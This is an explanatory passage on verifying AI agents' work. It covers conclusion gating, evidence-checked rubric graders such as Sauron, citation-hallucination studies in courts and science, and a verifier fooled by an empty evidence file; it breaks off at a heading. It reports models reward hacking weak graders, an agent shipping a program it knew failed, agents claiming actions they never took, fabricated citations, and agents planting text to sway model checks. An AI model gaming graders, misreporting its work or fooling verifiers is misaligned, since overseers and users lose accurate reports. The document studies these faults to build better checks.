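For example, a company might accept a report of a software flaw if it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory. If the agent finds that the curator's review is missing, it might accept the report anyway or give up without checking for the link.

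PRIME handles both mistakes with one set of rules. A person or a model first writes down every combination of checks that would justify each conclusion. The runtime, a program separate from the agent, stores a hash of these rules (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them) before it allows the first check. It records each result as true or false in a ledger and refuses a conclusion unless at least one of its combinations is complete. It also points the agent to checks that could still justify a stronger conclusion. If the agent stops early, an optional "completion" step runs those checks.

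Khosravi and Huo prove that, whatever the agent does, the user sees only conclusions that the fixed rules allow given the recorded results. The proof assumes that the runtime records results faithfully and that its fixed templates don't overstate them. They add that "Authorization is not truth". A conclusion can still be false if the rules are wrong or a check returned the wrong value.

The main test of PRIME used 480 tasks built from public records on software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Without a gate, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, saw the rules and its own ledger but still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks, including 67 that contradicted its ledger. With PRIME the figure was zero, which was guaranteed because the benchmark judged answers by the same rules PRIME enforced and every check was exact. The rules came with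 the task files, so the benchmark didn't test the hashing step.

The scores for useful answers are more informative. Stronger conclusions earn more credit, and false ones earn none. Refusing unjustified conclusions gave an average of 30.1 out of 100, because the agent tended to settle for the first conclusion it was allowed to report. Pointing it to further checks raised the average to 45.5, and the completion step raised it to 59.2, the highest possible. A simple script with no language model also scored 59.2, so an agent is useful only when someone must first find out where the evidence is. Khosravi and Huo's adaptation of ResearchLoop also reported no unjustified conclusions, and it scored 47.7.

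The guarantee is weaker when the checks or rules are unreliable. In 240 tasks where a language model had to judge a piece of text, PRIME reported false conclusions on 4.6%, about the same as the agent without a gate (4.2%). Requiring a second, agreeing judgment cut PRIME's rate to 0.8%.

In another test, a model wrote the rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. With completion, PRIME reached a stronger conclusion than an independent tracker of the same trials on 3.2% of 600 registrations. The agent without a gate never did, mostly because it stopped at weaker conclusions. A script that applied the same rules to all 1,999 registrations in the test set made 70 such errors, 55 of which involved a certification that can extend the deadline. The model had left that exception out of the rules, and PRIME enforced them as written.

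## Grading an agent by checking each claim at its source

An experiment usually ends in a number that a program can look up, but no single number shows whether an assistant has put someone's finances in order. That task may involve dozens of steps and changes to several files. People who evaluate such agents often write a *rubric*, a list of requirements such as "the report includes February's rent". A grader, usually a language model, marks each requirement as met or unmet.

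Developers also use these marks as rewards in training, where a model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong grader. Three stronger models then checked whether it deserved to pass the requirements it had newly learned to pass. In the medical run with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of the new passes early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Most of the undeserved passes went to answers that met only part of a requirement or never stated the required point.

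### The house-fund report

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a grader from Scale AI. Sauron's generator is a model that investigates the agent's work and proposes findings. A finding counts only after the verifier, a separate component, has checked it.

In their example, a user asks an assistant, "Track my February spending and update my house-fund report." The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but its run contains 51 logged events. The rubric has 30 requirements, including these:

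- The stored house-fund goal is $20,000.
- The saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data.
- The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total.

Sauron reads two sources. The *state* is what the run left behind, such as files and stored values. The *log* records the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Sauron checks the first requirement against the state alone and the second against both sources. It can check the third only against the log, because looking up an account changes nothing in the final files.

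The grading works as follows:

1. A small model groups requirements that probably need the same evidence. It also writes a short guide to the run, which can't itself count as evidence.
2. An investigator model looks through the state and the log in small pieces. It finds a goal of $20,000, an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report, and an Amazon total of $1,832.48 in the account data.
3. It submits each finding as a claim with an evidence type and a locator. The claim about the goal has the type "state value match" and the locator "budget.house_fund.goal".
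4. The evidence verifier fetches whatever is at the locator and checks the claim against it.
5. The investigator proposes a mark for each requirement, and a finalizer accepts the mark only if verified claims support it.

The goal and the Chase lookup pass, but the Amazon total fails. Each mark comes with a receipt listing the claims and their locators, so a person can look up the same evidence.

### Matching the check to the claim

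Sauron has twelve evidence types, and each one determines what the locator must contain. A claim about the order of two events must cite exactly two different events. A claim that the log and the state disagree must cite both. If the investigator claims that the agent never used a particular tool, the verifier checks every recorded tool call, because a search that found nothing may have covered only part of the log.

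*EIO-Agents* (2026) argues that most agent evaluation lacks such a rule about what a piece of evidence may establish. If the only evidence is a user's request to send an email, a panel's unanimous agreement that the agent sent it does not prove that it did.

Ordinary code compares exact claims with their sources. It checks whether the stored goal equals $20,000, whether one event came before another, or whether a file exists. For free text, it also accepts a longer value that contains the expected words, so an expected "paid" would match a note that reads "not paid".

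A claim that needs interpretation goes to a *faithfulness checker*, a separate call to a language model that receives only the claim and the cited passage, not the investigator's reasoning. In the example, the claim is that the report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases. The passage can support this claim even if the report is wrong about the cause. The checker uses the same model as the investigator, so both may miss the same errors even though they run in separate conversations. Sauron sensibly rejects the claim if it can't read the checker's answer.

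The investigator may revise a rejected claim and submit it again. In the example, the claim that the agent emailed the report fails because the verifier can't retrieve the cited source. If the investigator runs out of time or budget, Sauron marks the remaining requirements as unmet and adds a note that evidence was missing.

### Agreement with human graders

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal assistant based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. People had labelled 2,586 requirements, about 30% of them as unmet. A grader that approved everything would therefore be about 70% accurate, so the main score is F1 for the unmet requirements.

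F1 combines *precision*, the share of the grader's "unmet" marks that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the truly unmet requirements that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent fails 16 requirements, and a grader marks 10 as unmet, 8 of them correctly. The grader's precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.62. A grader that approves everything has an F1 of zero because it finds none of the failures.

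With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96 and cost $298 to run. Its best rival, Gandalf, scored 0.92 and cost $388. Sauron disagreed with the human labels 65 times, compared with 121 times for Gandalf, even though their F1 scores were close. Sauron also scored higher than Gandalf with each of the seven other models tested.

Two human graders, working separately, agreed on 95% of the requirements, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Sauron matched the final labels on 97%, which leaves little room for improvement on this test.

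Harder tasks would probably lower the scores. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced Gandalf and tested it on personal-assistant and investment-banking tasks. Gandalf gave the wrong mark on 5.3% of the personal-assistant requirements and 9.2% of the banking ones. Among the banking categories, its error rates were highest, at around 15% to 16%, for visual presentation and for tracing a value from one file or sheet to another. Sanayei and colleagues didn't test Sauron on banking tasks.

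### Faults planted in the record

The 100 runs contain whatever mistakes the assistant happened to make. For a more controlled test, Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of runs, each with a faulty version and a clean one. The 13 kinds of fault include an agent claiming to have done something it never did, and a tool reporting that it saved a value that is missing from the final state.

Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf doesn't normally receive the log, which put it at a disadvantage, so Sanayei and colleagues also tested it with the full log. It then caught 74% of the faults and raised false alarms on 7% of the clean versions. Autorubric, a simpler grader that makes one model call per requirement, caught 84% with the log and raised false alarms on 13%.

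The differences were largest where the log and the state conflicted. When a tool reported a save that hadn't happened, Sauron's detection rate was 100 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate. The detection rate was 10 points lower than the false-alarm rate for Gandalf with the log, and 20 points lower for Autorubric. Autorubric's failure is unsurprising because it could not inspect the final state. Gandalf's failure is more informative because it missed the conflict despite having access to both the log and the state.

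However, Gandalf kept its standard instructions, while Sauron's instructions direct the investigator to look for conflicts between the log and the state and provide an evidence type for reporting them. Some of Sauron's lead may therefore come from its more specific instructions. Sauron was weaker on actions moved out of order, where its detection rate was 69 points above its false-alarm rate, while Autorubric with the log had a perfect score.

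Real errors were harder to find. TRAIL is a set of 148 agent logs in which people have marked 841 errors of 21 kinds. On the larger part of TRAIL, Sauron had an F1 of 0.53 for detecting which kinds of error were present, compared with 0.46 for both rivals. It found 73% of the marked locations, compared with 55% for the better rival. Sauron cost about twice as much as either rival here, because ruling out an error can mean reading the whole log.

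### Where the gain comes from

Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of Sauron one at a time and measured the effect on 860 marks. The full system scored 0.96 on these as well.

| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost relative to full Sauron |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the log | −0.15 | 1.00× |
| Whole log supplied at once | +0.01 | 3.03× |
| No checking of claims | −0.03 | 0.60× |
| No faithfulness checker | −0.03 | 0.66× |
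| No mechanical checks | 0.00 | 1.01× |
| Separate session for each requirement | −0.01 | 1.63× |

Access to the log matters far more than checking the claims, the feature the paper is named for. A strong investigator seems to report what it reads accurately most of the time, so a second component has few false claims to catch. The mechanical checks added nothing measurable because exact claims were fairly rare in this set and the faithfulness checker handled them well.

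The figure for the log is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because 354 of the 860 marks come from the planted-fault test, where many of the faults are visible only in the log. The figure for claim checking may understate the effect of the whole design, because even with checking switched off, Sauron still rejected claims whose locators didn't point to anything, and the finalizer still required evidence for each mark. A drop from 0.96 to 0.93 also means that the number of mistakes rose by more than half.

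For someone who only wants to compare agents, a 40% saving may be worth those extra mistakes. In training, however, an agent that gets rewards from a grader's mistakes will make them more common, as the experiment with GPT-4o-mini showed. Checking claims might then be worth much more than 0.03. Nobody has yet tested this with Sauron. Sanayei and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could leave text in its files or messages to sway the model-based checks.

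### Disagreements about the requirement

In 62 of the 65 cases where Sauron's judgments differed from the human labels, the difference came from different readings of the requirement, not from a dispute over the evidence.

Sauron was stricter than the human graders in 48 cases. For example, one report was required to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026, but gave only "May 22". The humans accepted this and Sauron didn't. Sauron was more lenient in a few other cases, such as when it accepted separate debt payments of $1,470 and $570 where the rubric called for a stated total of $2,040.

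More evidence can't settle these cases, because everyone already agrees on what the report contains. The rubric sets the standard, and it doesn't specify whether the year matters. Its writer could remove some of this ambiguity, but probably not all, since these requirements had already passed a check for ambiguity.

### Ranking the state above the record

Sauron uses the log to decide whether a requirement was met when the log is the right place to look. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for the outcome of a task. It distinguishes *record evidence*, which comes from the agent's logged tool calls, from *state evidence*, which comes from inspecting or running what the agent delivered. For example, a log showing that the tests passed is record evidence, while running the tests again on the delivered files produces state evidence.

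The system first turns the task into a list of conditions and decides which kind of evidence each one needs. The model that lists the conditions for the final outcome never sees the agent's work or explanation, so the agent can't narrow the task to passing the provided tests. Other models propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the results into one of five verdicts, which from best to worst are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted.

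Record evidence can't satisfy or refute a condition that needs state evidence. If all the evidence for the outcome comes from the record, the verdict is "unverified", even when every check passed. This is a good rule for outcomes, because a file may have changed since the log entry was written. It wouldn't suit the requirement to consult the Chase account first, because the log is the only evidence of that.

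Sun and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each task. The verifier tries to pick a successful attempt, and its choice affects the result only on the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier picked a successful attempt on 30 of them. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores the written record, did so on 24 with the same underlying model and on about 28 in its best published set-up, which used a different model.

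The margin may be smaller than it looks because, when several attempts tie for first place, the test counts a success if any of them passed, and five broad verdicts produce ties more easily than fine-grained scores do. Checking is also slower, taking tens of minutes per attempt, while LLM-as-a-Verifier takes seconds per comparison.

The system's most persuasive result is a single counterexample. One task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and a matching eigenvector, which is a vector that the matrix only stretches. The benchmark gave one attempt full marks, but Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found a two-by-two matrix that the program gets wrong. Multiplying the program's vector by this matrix should give a second entry of 0, but it gives 0.53.

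Anyone can repeat that multiplication. The benchmark missed the fault because its correctness tests used only one matrix of each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers. Sun and colleagues call this attempt reward hacking. A similar failure had appeared in the agent's own stress test, but the agent delivered the program anyway.

### When the state is the agent's own work

State evidence has a weakness too, because the agent produced the state. In two of the six tasks where Agent-as-a-Verifier chose badly, it verified a failed attempt by comparing the agent's result with something else the agent had made. One task was to recover a damaged database, and the verifier used the agent's repaired copy as the reference for what the database should contain. The comparison succeeded, but it couldn't detect a mistake in the repair.

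Using a stronger verifier model removed some errors of this kind. One task was to find the document fifth most similar to a query. The weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, relied on the agent's own ranking and verified a wrong answer. With the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the claim was only that the agent's log listed this document fifth, and the verdict fell to "partial". But Terra made the same mistake as Luna on the database.

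Both models also rejected a correct video-processing program because it imported the standard module "sys", which wasn't on the task's list of libraries. This resembles Sauron's strict readings, and the task was one of two where an overly literal reading ruled out the only successful attempt.

### Allowing the verdict "unknown"

Sauron has to mark every requirement as met or unmet. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba Cloud that also allows "unknown". For example, an agent that handles refunds passes if the evidence establishes that it met every obligation, such as moving the money exactly once and changing no other order. It fails if the evidence establishes a violation, and otherwise the verdict is "unknown".

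Gao ran agents 32 times in small simulated worlds. Of the 30 runs that finished, 23 were judged passes, two failures and five unknown. In the five unknown runs, the agent had to ask a document's owner for instructions before creating the document. It asked, but the test supplied no reply. A checker that looked only for the finished document marked all five as failures, although the agent had been right to ask.

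A larger test shows how easily missing evidence can lead a checker to fail an agent wrongly. Gao took 192 runs in which an agent handled a shop's returns. Complete records showed that 187 of the returns met the requirements and five didn't. Gao then hid the required fields from copies of the records. The original checker marked all 192 runs as failures, while a version that first tested whether the evidence was complete labeled them all "unknown".

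Reporting unknowns also turns the overall score into a range. When Gao hid the evidence for half of the 192 returns, the other half contained 92 successes. The overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 47.9%, if every hidden return had failed, to 97.9%, if every one had succeeded. The true rate, 97.4%, lies inside this wide range. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* applies the same idea to published benchmarks, with separate labels for records that support a score, contradict it or leave it undecided.

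AgentEval also checks whether old evidence still belongs to the claim it is meant to support. Gao made 48 altered copies of the evidence from finished runs. Checking file hashes alone caught the 12 with missing or changed files. In the other 36, the files were intact but a link in the record was wrong; for example, it named the wrong specification or random seed. AgentEval's full check caught all 48. Gao chose faults that the full check was designed to catch, so the result confirms that the check works but doesn't show how common such faults are.

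When evidence is missing, "unknown" is a more accurate verdict than "unmet", but if it earns a higher training reward, an agent that has failed can gain by leaving less evidence behind. Sauron's rule removes this incentive by treating undecided requirements as unmet. As a result, an agent sometimes loses credit because the grader ran out of budget, which explains two of the 65 disagreements.

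## Citations that must resolve and numbers that must match the data

Sauron looks up its evidence in files and logs from the agent's own run. Research reports and legal briefs mostly cite other people's publications, such as court decisions, scientific papers and official statistics. These are better evidence in one respect, because the generator usually can't tamper with them. But the generator can cite a source that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't contain what the sentence claims.

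*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, has an example of each failure. One AI-written claim correctly put the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys at $35 billion, but the link cited for it had never existed. Another gave February 2024 as the date Britain's competition regulator closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace. Its link led to the regulator's page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November.

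### Four questions about a reference

Whether a citation "checks out" depends on which of these questions someone is asking:

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A program with a good catalogue |
| Does the quoted passage occur in it? | A program with the full text |
| Does the passage support the sentence? | A reader or a model judge |
| Is the passage true? | No check of the citation alone |

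Judging whether a source supports a sentence takes interpretation, because the sentence rarely repeats the source word for word. Someone who has only the citation and its source can check what the source contains but not whether the sentence is true, because the source may be wrong.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, has a model judge whether a claim is supported and, separately, whether it is true. The judge may use only the cited source to assess support, but it may use any evidence it has to assess truth. A claim is therefore unsupported if the cited source doesn't back it, even if another source does. A page that the system failed to fetch doesn't count as a contradiction. The truth verdict is a closer measure of whether the claim is true, but it also depends on what sources contain.

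### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the count at 2,334 on 23 November. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

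Charlotin labels the errors as "fabricated", "false quotes" or "misrepresented", which correspond to the first three questions. On 5 May 2026, a federal court in Maine struck a brief in *Fuller v. Hyde School*. The lawyer, who had used Claude or ChatGPT, had made one error of each kind. On the same day, Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in *Payne v. The State*, where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. Two cited cases were fabricated and two were misrepresented. The court threw out the trial judge's order and imposed a six-month ban on appearing before it.

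New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because he adds cases as he learns of them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently, though that study's results go only up to GPT-5.1.

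The database mostly covers errors that a court noticed, and invented cases are the easiest to notice. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool that finds a case from its citation. A version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on file and flags those it can't find. This takes very little effort, and searching for the function invented in the false curl report would have been similarly easy. Hicks, writing for the project, says the tool doesn't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for, which takes "a careful read".

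### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific references are harder to look up because no catalogue lists every paper, book and report. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases and found matches for 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and helped repair garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for these on Google Scholar.

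Some real references always fail a search like this, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the failures above the rate from before language models came into wide use. They did not label individual references as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of working papers in social science, law and the humanities. If the trend held to the end of the year, four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

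*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

These results are hard to reconcile. The journal articles that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. The *Lancet* study counted only references it identified as fabricated, so it probably missed many. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured may also reflect other changes since 2022 that made references harder to match. The true rate could be anywhere between the two estimates, but both studies found a steep rise.

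Smaller studies found the same rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed fabrications at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Of the study's 464 candidates across several venues, manual checking confirmed only 30 as fabricated. A verifier that treated every suspicious reference as fake would therefore wrongly accuse many authors.

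A lookup can also accept a fake reference. In their last step, Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as real if several papers cited the same title. This is a sensible way to find obscure works, but it would also accept an invented title that enough authors had copied. Their method checks only titles, so it would accept a real paper listed with false authors too. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 50 AI survey papers, found such a reference, an entry for the CodeMixBench benchmark with two invented co-authors added.

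The same audit corrected an error in its first version, which had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. Three of those papers contained nine of the thirteen fabricated references. A result of "no fakes found" is meaningless if the checker has read no citations.

### Finding the quoted words

A program that has the full text of a source can search it for a quotation. It needs rules for line breaks, omissions and changed capitals, but it doesn't need to understand the subject. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) use this check in a system that audits the actions of AI agents. They write that it "establishes occurrence", "not semantic correctness". A quotation can appear at its cited place and still be false, or mean something other than what the generator takes it to mean. For example, a judge may set out a losing argument in full before rejecting it, and the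 search would still find a sentence quoted from that argument.

The check is also easy to avoid. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that his brief contained made-up quotations. His correction deleted the quotation marks but still misdescribed the decisions. The cases were real, so a lookup would have found them, and without quotation marks a quotation check would have had nothing to test. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

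### Real sources that don't support the sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in AI research reports. They gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 questions. A program split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its link and recorded whether the page opened. A model judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and, separately, whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. The researchers had calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand.

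| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked in this comparison, but fewer than half of the linked pages supported the sentences that cited them. Support was the lowest of the three scores for all 14 models.

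Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, which is misleading because a true sentence fails if the cited page doesn't contain the fact. Their method probably also makes the scores too low. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the link wasn't meant to support. The topic judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down.

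*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites much higher scores from another test, a framework called FACT, in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The tests covered different systems and questions, so neither range can be taken as the general rate. The gap between the share of links that work and the share that support the sentence is a more reliable finding.

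When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the models' links still worked and stayed on topic, but the linked sources supported the claims less often. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) investigated where research systems lose the support for their claims. These systems often have several agents that pass notes to one another, so the researchers compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts copied from single pages had lost important context, and 62% of the sentences in summaries of all the pages from a search had mistakes. But 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the main agent, which assembles the report. About a third of that agent's errors were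 claims its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out one of the sources a sentence depended on. Telling the main agent to avoid uncited notes and giving it raw extracts raised the share of supported claims by 5%.

All these figures depend on model judges, which have difficulty telling whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. One claim was that a Taylor series, a way to approximate a function, is a finite sum. The cited textbook page is on topic but contradicts the claim, because it defines Taylor series as infinite sums. The judges' F1 scores for recognising support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. A judge that approved everything would have scored 0.31, because the sources supported only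 18.4% of the claims. Ordinary reports are probably easier to judge than this deliberately difficult test set.

Legal research tools have the same weakness. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions written in advance. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the error rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal database. These rates include both invented and misdescribed cases, and the tools date from 2024. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law but cited the case that overruled it, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

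Sometimes the source nearly supports the sentence. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule is real and sets that deadline for most civil cases, but the limit is 60 days when the United States is a party, so the citation supports only "usually 30 days". Whether the judge is a human or a model, catching the error requires prior knowledge of the exception or reading far enough to find it.

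### Restricting a model to a list of sources

Developers who don't trust a language model to cite real sources can use the software library citeformer to restrict it to a numbered list they supply. The model writes by choosing each small piece of text from many candidates, according to their probabilities. When it reaches a citation, citeformer sets the probability of every source number that isn't on the list to zero. Ordinary code then writes the reference list from the stored details of each source, so the model can't change an author or a title.

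This works only when the developer runs the model directly. For some commercial models, citeformer instead relies on the provider to reject any reply that contains a citation number outside the list. citeformer's *Guarantees* reports a test in which the prompt demanded citations to sources 7 and 8 when only six sources existed. The model always cited the nonexistent sources when unrestricted and couldn't cite them when restricted.

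Blocking citations to sources that don't exist does nothing to ensure that the cited source supports the claim. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a model is about to cite source 7 with a probability of 60%, source 2 with 30% and source 5 with 10%. Source 7 doesn't exist. Blocking it raises the other two to 75% and 25%, regardless of what either source contains. A program could have caught the citation to source 7, but somebody has to read source 2 to find out whether it is relevant.

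A setting that requires a citation in every sentence makes this more likely. If the search returned irrelevant passages, the model "has to cite them anyway", according to the documentation. The same setting cuts sentences off at 240 characters by default, sometimes in the middle of a clause, and puts the citation at the cut. If the cut removed "unless the United States is a party", the cited sentence would be broader than its source. citeformer can optionally check whether the source supports the sentence, but it uses a model to do so.

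Giving a model real documents is a weaker measure than restricting what it can cite. An April 2026 entry in Charlotin's database records three fabricated cases and lists LexisNexis's Protégé as the tool.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Numbers allow a stricter check than sentences do, because a program can compare two numbers without interpreting them. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, designed such a check at the World Bank, loosely inspired by proof-carrying code. It works as follows:

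1. A data service gives the model a set of records. Each has an identifier, an indicator such as economic growth, a country, a year, a value and a unit.
2. The model writes its answer and tags each number with the identifier of the record it came from.
3. The program that displays the answer looks up the record and compares its value with the number in the text, under a stated rule.
4. If they match, the program marks the number as verified. If they don't, it shows a warning. A number without a tag gets no mark, and the reader should treat it as unverified.

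The design fails closed. Only the display program can add the verification mark, so a model cannot produce it by typing a tick or the word "verified". The third step also makes a comparison that EviBound omits, since EviBound checks a logged result against a range but not against the number in the report.

In Solatorio's demonstration, a user asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The record's value is 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. Under the exact rule the two numbers differ, so the program shows a warning, even though most people would call the answer correct. Other rules are more forgiving:

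| Number in the text | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.69% | Exact match | Warning |
| 5.69% | Two decimal places | Verified |
| 6% | Whole number | Verified |
| about 5.8% | Within 2% of the value, with "about" | Verified |
| 5.8% | Within 2% of the value, without "about" | Warning |
| 5.69%, no tag | Any | No mark |

For the fourth row, 2% of the value is about 0.114, so anything from 5.578% to 5.806% passes.

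Solatorio's rounding rule is flawed because it rounds both the displayed number and the record before comparing them. Under the whole-number rule, 6.4% passes too, because 6.4 and the recorded 5.692 both round to 6, even though no correct rounding of 5.692 gives 6.4. It would be safer to round only the record and require the displayed number to equal the result.

Solatorio suggests that data providers publish the rule for matching numbers with their data, such as an exact match for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth. That seems right, since a generator that set its own rule could pass more easily by setting a loose one.

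The paper has no figures on how often models tag their numbers, though Solatorio mentions early experiments with "reasonable recall" and calls for more work. If a model tags only a few of its numbers, the marks are still reliable but not very useful.

### When the number matches and the answer is wrong

Solatorio proves that any number the program marks as verified matches an existing record under the rule. He calls this property soundness. It is weaker than a guarantee that the program never accepts a false claim.

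If somebody at the data service had typed 6.59 instead of 5.69 and the model copied 6.59 exactly, the number would pass the strictest rule and get its mark. Solatorio proposes an optional digital signature on each record, which would show that the record came from the World Bank and that nobody had altered it since, but a record published with the typing error would carry the same signature.

A model can also cite a correct record that doesn't answer the user's question. Suppose the user asks how much output per person grew in the Philippines, and the model gives the exact figure from the record for the whole economy. If the population grew by 1%, output per person grew by only about 4.6%. The model could also write that Vietnam's economy grew by 5.69201612823412% and attach the Philippine record. The record includes the country, the year and the indicator, but Solatorio's rules compare only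 the values. A reader who hovered over the mark could see the record's details and notice the mismatch. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers were likewise real values that had a different meaning in the agent's files.

In Solatorio's demonstration, the model writes that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the record marks the figure as a projection. With a looser rounding rule, the number would pass verification, but the unsupported word "projected" would remain.

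Solatorio acknowledges these limits and describes the guarantee as "correspondence to a chosen source, not ultimate truth". Comparing the record with the Philippine statistics office's own figure would catch a typing error at the World Bank but not a mistake by the statistics office, because the World Bank probably got its figure from that office.

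## A verifier that accepted false results without checking them

Solatorio's verification marks depend on comparing each number with its record. If a bug made the display program skip that comparison, a wrong number would get the same mark as a right one. Erik Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes bugs of this kind in a verifier he wrote. An outside engineer found the first bug, and Hill then found four more. He also measured how many of the verifier's other checks could be removed without any test failing.

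### What a bundle contains

Hill's format, Verifiable Agent Claims, packages a set of results so that a stranger can check them offline. A bundle contains:

- evidence files, such as the results of individual tests, each listed with its hash
- headline numbers, such as how many verdicts the tests produced
- a list of checks, which tie the headline numbers to quantities that the verifier can recompute from the files.

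The verifier checks the files against their hashes, recomputes the quantities and compares them with the headline numbers. If every check passes, it reports that it has recomputed the declared results from the evidence. A public registry copies the headline numbers of accepted bundles, so it publishes any false number the verifier accepts.

Checking the hashes can't reveal a false headline number, because whoever makes the bundle supplies both the files and the hashes. They can change a file and list its correct new hash. The verifier can therefore detect a false number only by recomputing it.

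### 9,999 verdicts and an empty file

The outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, made a bundle that declared 9,999 verdicts when the data contained 3. He replaced one evidence file with the single word "null", which means an empty value in many data formats, and listed the correct hash for the new file. The verifier checked whether any recomputed values disagreed with the headline number. The null file yielded no values, so the verifier found no disagreement and passed the bundle.

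This was a vacuous pass. Hill uses the term for both empty comparisons and missing checks, so it covers a file that no check reads.

### Four more missing checks

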